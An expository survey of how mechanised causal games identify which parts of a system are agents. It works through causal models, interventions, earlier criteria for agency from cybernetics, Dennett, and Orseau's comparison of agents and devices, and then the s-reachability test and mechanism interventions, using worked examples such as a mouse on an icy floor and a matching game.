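# Identifying which parts of a system are agents in mechanised causal games

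## The question and the causal models it needs

A mechanised causal game is a mathematical model of a system in which some parts may make decisions. It represents events, such as an action and its outcome, and the rules that govern them. AI safety researchers use these models to work out which parts of a system are agents, meaning parts that choose their actions for the outcomes those actions bring about. The approach combines the theory of causation with game theory.

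Suppose a company asks an AI model to work through a backlog of refund claims. The model writes a script that approves every claim under fifty dollars, sends the money with a payment tool, and starts another copy of itself to handle the disputed claims. Some parts of this arrangement make choices and others only transmit choices made elsewhere, but it is not obvious which are which. The script contains a condition, so in a loose sense it "decides" each claim. The copy runs on the same trained parameters as the model that started it, so one could treat it as an extension of that model. The neutral word for the script, the tool, or the copy is *delegate*, which means anything an AI acts through, whether or not it makes choices of its own.

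Ordinary usage does not settle such cases. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that humans can be almost perfectly agentic in some settings and as manipulable as tools in others, and that a goal-directed AI system can emerge from components that are not agents. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, add that AI agents may interact with copies of themselves or have access to each other's parameters, which may require different notions of rational behaviour. Kenton and colleagues propose, roughly, that a part of a system is an agent's decision if changing the consequences of its actions would change the rule behind it. To make this precise, they need a model of causes, a model of choices, and a way to distinguish a choice from the rule that produced it.

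### Causes and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each. The equation for a variable V takes the values of V's direct causes and a random noise term, and returns the value of V:

V = f(direct causes of V, noise of V)

The noise stands for whatever the modeller leaves out. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) makes the usual simplifying assumption that every variable has its own noise term and that these terms are independent. The model's causal graph has an arrow from W to V whenever V's equation depends on W.

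Kenton and colleagues illustrate most of their ideas with a small example. A mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Cheese lies on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Three variables describe a trial: D is the direction the mouse chooses, X is the square where it ends up, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is a chain, D → X → U. X equals D unless the mouse slips, and U equals 1 if the cheese is at X. The slip is the noise in the equation for X, and the cheese's location is the noise in the equation for U.

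An intervention replaces an equation. The intervention do(X = right) replaces the equation for X with the constant "right", as if someone had picked up the mouse and put it on the right-hand square. The mouse then finds cheese with probability 0.9, whichever way it had meant to go. Intervening differs from seeing the mouse on the right. Suppose the mouse picks its direction by a coin toss. An observer who sees it on the right should think it 75% likely that it chose right, because most arrivals there are not slips. An observer who put it there learns nothing about its choice, so the probability stays at 50%. A soft intervention replaces one equation with another without fixing the variable to a constant, such as salting the floor so that p rises to 0.95.

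Because the model represents the noise separately, it can also answer questions about what would have happened on a particular trial. For example, if the mouse chose right but ended up on the left and found no cheese, we can ask whether it would have got the cheese by choosing left. Hammond and colleagues follow the standard procedure for such counterfactuals, which is to update the distribution over the noise given what happened, make the intervention, and compute the result. The observations imply that the mouse slipped and that the cheese was on the right. With the same slip and the cheese in the same place, choosing left would have taken the mouse to the right-hand square, so it would certainly have got the cheese, even though choosing left generally gives it a poor chance of doing so.

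Kenton and colleagues require a clear procedure for measuring each variable and for setting it. A variable's possible values must cover all cases without overlapping, and no value of one variable may logically exclude a value of another. This last condition causes more trouble than it seems to, and it comes up again below in the discussion of utilities.

### Decisions, decision rules and utilities

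A causal game is a causal model whose variables are labelled as chance, decision or utility variables. A *chance variable* has an equation, like any variable in a structural causal model. A *decision variable* has no equation because the agent chooses its value, but the model specifies what the agent observes when it decides. A *utility variable* is a quantity that an agent wants to be high, and an agent with several of them wants their sum to be high. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) treats decisions as coming from outside the model, so a causal influence diagram has probabilities for every variable except the decisions.

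The diagram of a causal game is called its game graph. Circles stand for chance variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities. Each agent has its own colour for its decisions and utilities. An arrow from a variable into a square means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. In the mouse's game graph, D is a square, X is a circle and U is a diamond. No arrow enters D because the mouse sees neither the ice nor the cheese before it chooses.

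Jørgensen and colleagues object to drawing utilities as variables. They imagine two agents who care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting as many as possible and the other as few as possible. If each agent had a utility variable, the value of either one would logically determine the other, but neither would cause the other. This would violate the condition on variables given above. They instead define a utility as a function of the ordinary variables, outside the graph. For a single mouse, the two ways of writing the model are equivalent.

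A decision is a single act, such as the mouse going right on one trial. A *decision rule* is the function that maps what the agent observes to a choice, or to a probability for each choice. The mouse observes nothing, so its rule is a single number, the probability r of going right.

The difference between act and rule is easier to see if the mouse can look at the cheese before it moves. Its rule then has to cover two cases, cheese on the left and cheese on the right, and four rules involve no randomness: always right, always left, toward the cheese, and away from the cheese. On a trial with the cheese on the right, "always right" and "toward the cheese" produce the same decision, so nobody could tell from that trial which rule the mouse follows. Over many trials, going toward the cheese succeeds whenever the mouse does not slip, which is 75% of the time, and always going right does slightly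 worse, as the arithmetic below shows.

A policy is the collection of decision rules for all of an agent's decisions. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes it as specifying "the missing structural function" for the decision. Once every agent has a policy, no equation is missing, and the game is an ordinary structural causal model in which interventions and counterfactuals make sense. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this for a system that shows a user political or apolitical posts. Once the system's policy is specified, one can ask how often the user would click if they held the opinions that apolitical posts would have given them.

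*Expected utility* is the average of an agent's total utility, weighted by probability, under a given set of policies. The mouse's utility is either 0 or 1, so its expected utility is simply its chance of getting the cheese:

- Choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70
- Choosing left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

In each line, the first product covers the trials where the mouse ends up on the right, and the second covers those where it ends up on the left. A mouse that goes right with probability r gets 0.30 + 0.40r, which is highest at r = 1, so randomising never helps it.

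In general, the advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 here. Right is therefore best when p and q are both above one half or both below it, and left is best when one is above and the other below, which are the conditions Kenton and colleagues state. If either equals one half, the choice makes no difference. The best rule thus depends on p and q, which describe the ice and the cheese, not the mouse.

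### Several agents at once

In a game with more than one agent, the best policy for one agent can depend on the policies of the others. An agent's policy is a *best response* if no alternative would give that agent a higher expected utility while the other agents' policies are held fixed. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. The mouse is the only agent in its game, so the Nash equilibrium is for it to go right.

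When a game has several Nash equilibria, rationality alone does not yield a single prediction. Hammond and colleagues describe a job market in which a worker, who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system observes only the worker's education. If each side plays a best response to the other, the worker's expected utility may be 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium.

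Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that an agent would have no reason to carry out. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* excludes them by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which is a part of the game that can be solved on its own. Hammond and colleagues give an example with two warehouse robots. Robot one fulfils orders quickly or slowly, and may break things if it is quick. Robot two sees which it does, then either stays put or patrols to make repairs, which uses a little energy and risks getting in the way. Suppose robot two always patrols. Robot one then does better to be quick (2 against 1), and when robot one is quick, robot two does better to patrol (5 against 4), so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if robot one were slow, nothing would break, and robot two would get 6 by staying put and only 5 by patrolling. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, robot two patrols only when robot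 one is quick. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium when they prove that their discovery algorithms work.

### Where the labels come from

The modeller, rather than any of this machinery, identifies the agent by deciding that D is a decision and U a utility and drawing them as a square and a diamond. Every later conclusion depends on that choice. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), a plain-language account of their paper, Kenton and colleagues ask how anyone knows that such a diagram is an accurate model of the system.

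Ordinary observation does little to identify agents, as the example of the mouse on the icy floor shows. Three things could be running on the floor: a mouse that wants cheese, a mouse that has no interest in cheese but likes the right-hand square for its own sake, or a clockwork toy that always runs right. The variables need different labels in each case. For the first mouse, the cheese variable U is the utility. For the second, its position X is the utility and U is a chance variable. The toy has no decision or utility. All three head right on every trial, slip equally often and reach the cheese 70% of the time, so no record of their movements, however long, would distinguish them. Moving one of them to another square on a single trial would not distinguish them either, because it would already have set off.

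They differ once someone permanently changes the cheese or the ice and gives the creature time to learn about it. The table shows the direction each would then take and its chance of reaching the cheese.

| Creature | Original set-up (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | Cheese mostly on the left (q = 0.1) | Floor reverses most moves (p = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that wants cheese | right, 0.70 | left, 0.70 | left, 0.70 |
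| Mouse that wants the right-hand square | right, 0.70 | right, 0.30 | left, 0.70 |
| Clockwork toy | right, 0.70 | right, 0.30 | right, 0.30 |

A modeller who labels the toy's direction a decision, with cheese as its utility, will wrongly expect the toy to turn left when the cheese moves. A modeller can also make the opposite error, labelling the cheese-loving mouse's direction a chance variable and concluding that nothing in the system seeks the cheese. An ordinary game graph cannot record how a rule responds to changes such as moving the cheese. Mechanism variables, which represent the rules themselves, make it possible to record this.

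Similar mistakes can arise with real AI designs. Actor-critic systems are common in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In these systems, a component called the critic estimates the reward of each action, and another called the actor acts on the estimates. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used this example to question the whole method of reading incentives off such graphs. An apparently reasonable diagram of the system treats the critic as an agent and the actor as a chance variable. On the usual analysis, an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. Neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on such a path in this diagram, so the analysis implies that the system is not trying to influence either. Kenton and colleagues answer that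 in any practical sense it is trying to influence both, and that the diagram is wrong because it leaves out an agent.

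## Criteria for agency before the causal test, 1940s to 2021

Engineers, philosophers and computer scientists proposed several criteria for agency before anyone tested for it with causal models. Three cases show how the criteria differ: a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, a thermostat that switches on a heater whenever the room is colder than its setting, and a firm that sets the price of its product to maximise profit. Kenton and colleagues use the rock as an example of something that produces an outcome without aiming at it. Most people would call the firm an agent, deny that the rock is one, and hesitate over the thermostat.

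### Cybernetics

Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) describes its field in the subtitle as "control and communication in the animal and the machine". The field's account of purpose comes from an earlier paper, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

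Rosenblueth and colleagues consider only an object's inputs and outputs. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it and passive otherwise. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal. This usually involves negative feedback, in which the object uses signals from the goal to detect how far off it is and reduce the gap, as a target-seeking torpedo does. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because its movement doesn't tend toward a final state.

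The rock fails this test because it is passive. The thermostat and its heater, taken together, pass because the gap between the room's temperature and the setting controls the heat. The firm passes if it adjusts its price as sales figures come in. If it instead sets a price from a survey and keeps it for the season, it resembles a snake striking at a frog. Rosenblueth and colleagues class the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback because it is too fast to correct.

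The thermostat therefore fits the criterion at least as well as the firm does, which is a problem if the criterion is meant to tell them apart. Correcting errors under a fixed rule differs from changing the rule. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on and making the room colder unless its designers stepped in. A firm whose customers began to treat a high price as a sign of quality could learn to charge more. A passage by W. Ross Ashby, another early writer on cybernetics, quoted in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, describes something closer to the ability to change the rule, a mechanism in learning organisms that tends to adapt to whatever environment acts on it.

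Rosenblueth and colleagues left causation out of their account of purpose and recommended studying purpose without it. They thought the concept had fallen into disrepute because people took it to imply a cause that comes after its effect.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his criterion on prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour,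 and that nothing more is required. On his view, whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact, even though people can choose whether to adopt it.

Dennett's reply to a very similar objection also answers the one about the rock. One could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. Dennett replies that the stance adds nothing here, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

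Dennett allows the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs but calls it a degenerate case. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to heat. If engineers gave it eyes to spot shivering occupants and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would be harder to reuse for another job and would respond to changes in its environment. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would exclude the simple thermostat. He holds that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, a link between stimulus and response fully explains the behaviour, and the same is true of the thermostat. A firm, however, may cut its price when a rival opens and raise it when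 costs go up, and only the pursuit of profit connects the two.

Dennett argues that agency does not depend on the observer's ignorance. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. He thinks they would still miss something real, because countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords would have placed the same order. He does not say how much better the intentional stance must predict before a system counts as an agent.

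### The comparison of agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They record a system's inputs x and outputs y at each step, and compare two classes of hypothesis. A *device* is a function from the history so far to a probability for each possible output. An *agent* has a utility function and a model of its environment, and it takes the actions with the highest expected utility, apart from occasional errors. Because many devices and many agents might fit, they take a weighted average over each class:

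M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x), summed over devices d

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x), summed over utility functions u

Here π_u is the behaviour of an agent with utility function u, and the weights w in each class add up to one. The two classes start with equal probability, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The better hypothesis is the one that makes the observed outputs more probable. Outputs with probability P can be encoded in about −log₂ P bits, so more probable outputs have shorter encodings. This is why Kenton and colleagues describe the criterion as one of compression.

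On this approach, a falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and saying that it "wants to reach the ground" does not. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The firm is an agent if "maximise profit" is much shorter than a list of its responses to every market condition.

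The result depends on the weights. A natural choice is to give a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. But a device can then contain an interpreter that runs any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the interpreter's length to the program. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but the penalty doesn't apply to the time agents spend planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on utility functions.

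They tested the method in a gridworld, a simulated grid of squares, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends on which of six things is in front of it and which of four moves it made last. That makes 24 contexts and 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, deterministic rules. An agent's goal is to reach one of the four balloons. The device and agent models both allow for errors at an unknown rate. In the table, a lower number means a better fit.

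| Path of the triangle | −ln M_d (device) | −ln M_g (agent) | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Toward one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
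| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device (probability 0.92) |

On the straight path, the gap of 6.85 makes the agent hypothesis about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis. For the wall-following path, the posterior printed in the paper implies a gap of 17.24, but the table gives 25.46. The device hypothesis is much more probable with either value.

The last two rows call for some caution. The triangle that changes direction counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals in that run. Without switching, the agent figure is 92.14 and the triangle is classed as a device. The random path fits both classes badly, and the 0.92 means only that the device class fits slightly better. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), one of several later attempts at a graded measure, notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only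 in small gridworlds.

### Two objections to the comparison

Kenton and colleagues object that when a system has very few possible behaviours, its policy is already so short that no goal can compress it further. The mouse on the icy floor confirms this. Suppose it observes nothing beforehand and goes right on all T trials. With the gridworld formulas, this record has a probability of 1/(T + 1) under the device class, and the same probability under the agent class if each possible goal favours one direction. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore exactly one half for any number of trials. It is also one half for any other mixture of lefts and rights, because both classes amount to the hypothesis that the mouse goes right with some unknown probability.

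A defender can reply that one half is the correct answer, since a clockwork toy would produce the same record. The defender can also ask for more varied data. Suppose the cheese is mostly on the right or mostly on the left, and the floor either preserves or reverses most moves, giving four settings. The creature can see which setting it is in and gets five trials in each. The candidate goals are the cheese and the right-hand square, weighted equally.

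- A device needs a separate entry for each setting, so the device class gives any creature that always makes the same move in a given setting a probability of (1/6)⁴ = 1/1296.
- If the creature always makes the best move for getting cheese, the agent class gives its record about 1/2 × 1/21 = 1/42. The probability that it is an agent is then about 97%.
- If it always goes right, each goal accounts for only half of its moves, and the probability that it is an agent falls to about 0.03%.

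The objection holds for a single choice in a single situation, but not when the same choice recurs in different situations. But the experimenter had to change the consequences of the creature's moves and let the creature know about the change. Kenton and colleagues propose this kind of experiment.

Their other objection is that the comparison considers only what a system actually does, so it may count accidentally optimal things, such as the rock, as agents. The gridworld formulas do make this mistake. Suppose a modeller lists four actions for the rock, staying put or moving in one of three directions, and four equally weighted goals, of which only blocking the pipe favours staying. After 25 steps without movement, the formulas give a probability of about 97% that the rock is an agent, because the device class has to learn a separate probability for each action, whereas the agent class has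 to learn only an error rate. Weights that favour short programs would avoid this mistake, because "stay put" is about as short as a rule can be.

Even with better weights, the comparison misclassifies more complicated accidents. A long price list might, by luck, give the most profitable price for every level of demand. The comparison would class the list as an agent because "maximise profit" is a shorter description than the list itself, even though the list would stay the same if customers became more sensitive to price. Orseau and colleagues accept a similar result for the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network only reacts to the board, but they see a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards it, because "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its network weights.

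A defender can reasonably say that such luck is very rare, so a long record of good choices is strong evidence that something was pursuing a goal, but the record does not show whose goal it was. In the gridworld, the experimenter can make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so a triangle heading straight for a balloon may only be carrying out someone else's plan. The defender's better answer is that the probability measures how useful a description is to an observer, as Orseau and colleagues intended. The price list is then no counterexample, but the comparison no longer tests whether the system would act differently if its actions had different consequences, which is Kenton and colleagues' question.

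### Optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) starts from the whole physical situation instead of a single object. An *optimising system* tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it. One example is a computer that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still reaches the same answer.

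Flint counts a ball and a valley as a weak optimising system because the ball rolls to the bottom wherever one puts it down. A rock that the current would carry into a gap in a pipe from anywhere upstream behaves the same way. A rock already wedged in the pipe is not an optimising system, because it merely stays where it is, like the bottle cap and the rock on a beach that Flint discusses. *Defining optimization* treats it as a difficulty that most definitions of optimisation include very simple, unimpressive physical systems. A thermostat together with its room qualifies, and so does a firm together with its market if prices recover after a shock.

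Flint does not try to say which part of such a system does the optimising. A person trying to make money needs a working liver, but Flint thinks asking whether the liver is an optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. He describes a property, retargetability, that might single out agents. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it pursue a different target with equal persistence, while no tiny change sends the ball to a different resting place. Kenton and colleagues reply that it is unclear how this would identify decisions in a causal graph, where intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. For instance, a new tax and a new instruction to the pricing manager both change the firm's price. They do not address Flint's requirement that the change be tiny, but an ordinary causal graph has no measure of the size of a change.

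### The future affecting the past

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought back the idea that Rosenblueth and colleagues had set aside. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), he calls an agent "a mechanism through which the future is able to affect the past". The agent has an abstract model of its actions' consequences before it chooses, and the actual consequences come after the choice, so nothing travels backward in time.

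The rock has no model of consequences. The thermostat responds to the present temperature and does not represent what the heater will do, although its designers presumably did. The firm qualifies if it forecasts its sales at different prices. This criterion separates the three cases more cleanly than the others do, but to apply it, an observer must be able to recognise such a model.

Garrabrant did not think existing causal models could represent this. The model of an outcome is a coarse version of the outcome. If a graph contains both, the natural arrow runs from the detailed version to the coarse one, but an agent uses the coarse version first. Leaving out that arrow does not help, because one could add another coarse copy after the outcome, and nothing in the graph would prevent the two copies from trading places. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*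 (2021), he said that a little of this problem appears whenever an agent makes a decision.

None of these criteria identifies which variable in a causal model is the decision. Suppose a model of a firm contains its costs, price, quantity sold and profit. The firm might choose the price and let customers determine the quantity, or choose the quantity and let the market determine the price. Rosenblueth, Dennett and Orseau all begin with an object already separated from its surroundings, so they could call the firm purposeful, rational or agent-like in either case. Flint would call the firm and its market an optimising system in either case. Garrabrant could say that the firm anticipates its profit, but he had no graph to show whether it does so by choosing the price or the quantity.

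## Mechanism variables and mechanised games, 2002 to 2023

A causal graph can show whether a firm chooses its price or its quantity only if it represents the firm's rule for setting the price as well as the price itself. A *mechanism variable* represents such a rule. The graph's ordinary variables, which represent events and quantities, are called *object-level variables*.

The statistician Philip Dawid drew rules this way in 2002. In his diagrams, as Kenton and colleagues describe them, each object-level variable has an extra parent (a direct cause) whose value fixes how the variable depends on its other causes. For the mouse on the icy floor, the extra parent of the position X would hold the probability p that the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and the extra parent of U would hold the probability q that the cheese is on the right. Salting the floor then changes the value of X's extra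 parent, so no equation has to be replaced.

Dawid acknowledged that these parameter nodes might be linked to one another, but he did not study the links. Without them, a diagram can show that the cheese might move and that the mouse's rule might change, but not that the rule changed because the cheese moved. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, note that Dawid later elaborated the theory, and Shpitser (2022), commenting on that later work, points out that it uses no counterfactuals.

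### When one rule matters to another

Work on links between decision rules began in game theory, as a way to compute equilibria faster. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2003) represent games as multi-agent influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows need not be causal. They call a decision D′ *strategically relevant* to a decision D if the agent choosing a rule for D needs to know the rule at D′ to choose well.

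An earlier paper of the same title, Koller and Milch (2001), gives an example in which Alice may build a patio, but a tree in Bob's garden blocks the view, and she considers poisoning it. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned the tree, but he can see whether it is sick and can pay for a tree doctor. Alice needs to know Bob's rule for calling the doctor because it affects the chance that the poison will work. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's rule because, once he sees that the tree is sick, the cause doesn't affect whether it will die.

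More exactly, Bob's rule is relevant to Alice's if changing Bob's rule, with all other policies fixed, can make a rule that was best for Alice no longer best. The change does not count if Alice's rule fails only because it prescribes something foolish for a situation that never arose under Bob's old rule, and she could have avoided the failure by choosing sensibly for that situation too.

Nobody could check this by trying every pair of policies, so Koller and Milch gave a test that uses only the graph. It relies on *d-connection*, which describes when learning about one variable can provide information about another, given what an observer already knows. Information travels along paths of arrows, in either direction, and each variable in the middle of a path can let it through or stop it. There are three cases:

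- **Chain (D → X → U).** The mouse's direction is a clue to whether it gets the cheese. For an observer who already knows where the mouse ended up, the direction adds nothing. Knowing the middle variable closes the path.
- **Fork (slip 1 ← ice → slip 2).** If two mice run on the same floor and one slips, the other is more likely to have slipped. An observer who already knows how icy the floor is learns nothing about one mouse from the other. Here too, knowing the middle variable closes the path.
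- **Collider (D → X ← slip).** The mouse's direction is no clue to whether it slipped. But an observer who sees it on the left, and then learns that it chose right, can conclude that it slipped. Knowing the middle variable, or one of its effects, opens the path.

Two variables are d-connected if at least one path between them is open. If every path is closed, the variables are independent in every model with that graph. If a path is open, they are dependent in at least one such model.

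Koller and Milch's test is called *s-reachability*. They applied it only to decisions, but Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, extended it to variables of any kind. To find out whether the rule behind a variable V matters to an agent choosing a rule for D:

1. Add a new parent to V, written M_V, whose values are the possible rules for V.
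2. Pick out the agent's utilities that lie downstream of D.
3. Treat D and everything the agent observes when choosing D as known.
4. V is s-reachable from D if M_V is d-connected to any of those utilities.

The steps follow from what the agent has to calculate. For each thing it might observe, it wants the action d with the highest value of

Σ_u P(u | d, observation) · u

where u ranges over the possible values of its downstream utilities. Utilities that D cannot affect contribute the same amount whatever the agent does, so they drop out. The rule behind V can affect the choice only if it can change the probability in this sum, and d-connection detects whether it can. The new parent M_V plays the same part as Dawid's parameter node, although Koller and Milch took it from work on probabilistic networks.

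In the mouse's graph, the path M_X → X → U is open because the mouse doesn't know where it will end up. The path M_U → U is also open because it has no middle variable that could close it. Both the ice and the cheese are therefore relevant, which agrees with the earlier calculation that the best direction depends on p and q.

If a variable fails the test, its rule is never relevant. Passing means only that its rule is relevant in some game with the same graph, which may not be the one at hand. For instance, X passes even when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side and the mouse therefore has no reason to care about the ice.

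### The matching game

Ann and Ben each pick heads or tails. Each has a separate machine that pays one coin if their picks match and nothing otherwise. Their picks are the decisions A and B, and their payouts are the utilities U_A and U_B.

Suppose first that they pick at the same time. If Ben picks heads with probability b, Ann can expect b coins from heads and 1 − b from tails. She should pick heads if b is above one half and tails if it is below, so she needs to know Ben's rule. In the graph, the path M_B → B → U_A is open because Ann doesn't know Ben's pick. By the same reasoning, Ben needs to know Ann's rule. Each rule is therefore relevant to the other, and the links M_A → M_B and M_B → M_A form a cycle, although there is no cycle among the picks and payouts.

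If Ben instead sees Ann's pick before making his own, his best rule is to copy her, whatever her rule is. In the graph, every path from M_A to U_B begins M_A → A and continues along an arrow out of A, so every path is closed because Ben knows A. Ann still has to choose without knowing Ben's pick. If he matches heads with probability h and tails with probability t, she expects h coins from heads and t from tails, so her best rule depends on his. The only remaining link is M_B → M_A, which runs against the order of play because Ann moves first but her rule depends on Ben's.

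A player who sees the other player's move may still need to know the decision rule behind it. Koller and Milch describe a card game in which one player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. If Ann is the first player and Ben the second, the path M_A → A ← card → U_B has a collider at A, Ann's bet. Ben observes A, which opens the path, so he needs to know how often Ann bluffs before he can judge from her bet what the card is likely to be.

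Koller and Milch used the links to solve games faster. When the links contain no cycle, a program can work out the rules one at a time, beginning with those that depend on no others. When there are cycles, it can solve each cycle as a smaller game. They tried this on a game in which landowners along a new road decide what to build. With four landowners, the standard method needs a table of more than 10²⁷ entries. Their method solved the game for 34 landowners in about 80 minutes.

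### Rules as part of the game

Hammond and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2023. A *mechanised game* is a causal game with a mechanism variable for every object-level variable and links among the mechanisms. These links run only into decision rules, from the mechanisms that the agent considers when choosing a rule. The description of the game fixes the values of the mechanisms for chance and utility variables, and the agents know these values. The resulting diagram is called a mechanised causal graph.

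A link shows that one rule depends on another mechanism, but not how. For this, Hammond and colleagues use a *rationality relation*, which gives the rules an agent might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. An ordinary equation would not do, because it returns a single value and an agent may be indifferent between several rules. If Ann plays a best response when she and Ben pick at the same time, her relation is:

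- if b > 1/2, always pick heads
- if b < 1/2, always pick tails
- if b = 1/2, pick heads with any probability

A relation must always allow at least one rule, but the rules it allows need not be optimal. Hammond and colleagues mention agents that choose a policy within a margin ε of the best, and even agents that choose at random.

A *rational outcome* is a set of rules that satisfies every agent's relation at once. The matching game with simultaneous picks has three: both players always pick heads, both always pick tails, or both toss a fair coin. These are the game's Nash equilibria, and each player can expect 1, 1 and 0.5 coins respectively. The cycle between M_A and M_B therefore represents two conditions that must hold together, rather than two rules that keep changing each other, and these conditions may have several solutions. If someone rewires Ben's machine to pay when the picks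 differ, the only rational outcome is for both players to toss a fair coin. If the players also cannot randomise, there is no rational outcome.

A mechanised game thus corresponds to a family of ordinary causal models, one for each rational outcome, so a question such as how many coins Ann can expect has a set of answers, one from each model.

The choice of rationality relation also affects which links belong in the graph. Take the version in which Ben sees Ann's pick, and suppose he only has to play a best response to her actual rule. If Ann always picks heads, "always heads" is a best response for Ben, because it never matters what he would do after tails. If Ann always picks tails, "always heads" is no longer a best response, so Ann's rule is relevant to Ben's and the cycle returns. Hammond and colleagues prove that, under plain best response, a mechanism is relevant if it passes the s-reachability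 test or if it can affect what the agent observes. The s-reachability test on its own corresponds to subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires Ben to respond well to both picks. An experimenter looking for links between rules must therefore assume something about how well agents prepare for situations they rarely meet.

### Changing a rule and changing an event

A *mechanism intervention* changes a rule early enough for any agent present to learn of the change and adapt. An *object-level intervention* changes the value of one variable after all the rules are settled, so no rule can change in response. Hammond and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions. The table shows what each player can expect in the simultaneous matching game when each kind of intervention makes Ann pick tails.

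| Rules beforehand | Object-level: Ann's pick becomes tails, and Ben's rule stays the same | Mechanism: Ann's rule becomes "always tails", and Ben adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Both always heads | 0 | 1 |
| Both always tails | 1 | 1 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.5 | 1 |

The effect of the object-level intervention depends on which equilibrium the players had reached. The mechanism intervention leaves Ben with only one best response, so its effect is the same in every row.

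Hammond and colleagues work through the same contrast in the job market. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. Hammond and colleagues give the worker's expected utility as −1.5 or 3.5 if someone sends the worker to university without the firm's knowledge. Any value in between is also possible, because the equilibrium where nobody goes to university doesn't determine how the firm would treat a graduate. If the firm instead knows that every worker will go, it expects 0.5 from offering a job and −0.5 from refusing one, so it offers the job and the worker can expect 3.5.

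They also consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament. If the firm knows about the lottery, it learns nothing from a worker's education and offers everyone a job. A worker's expected payoff is then 5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25. No equilibrium of the original game contains this lottery, so nobody could have found this result by observing workers and firms already in equilibrium.

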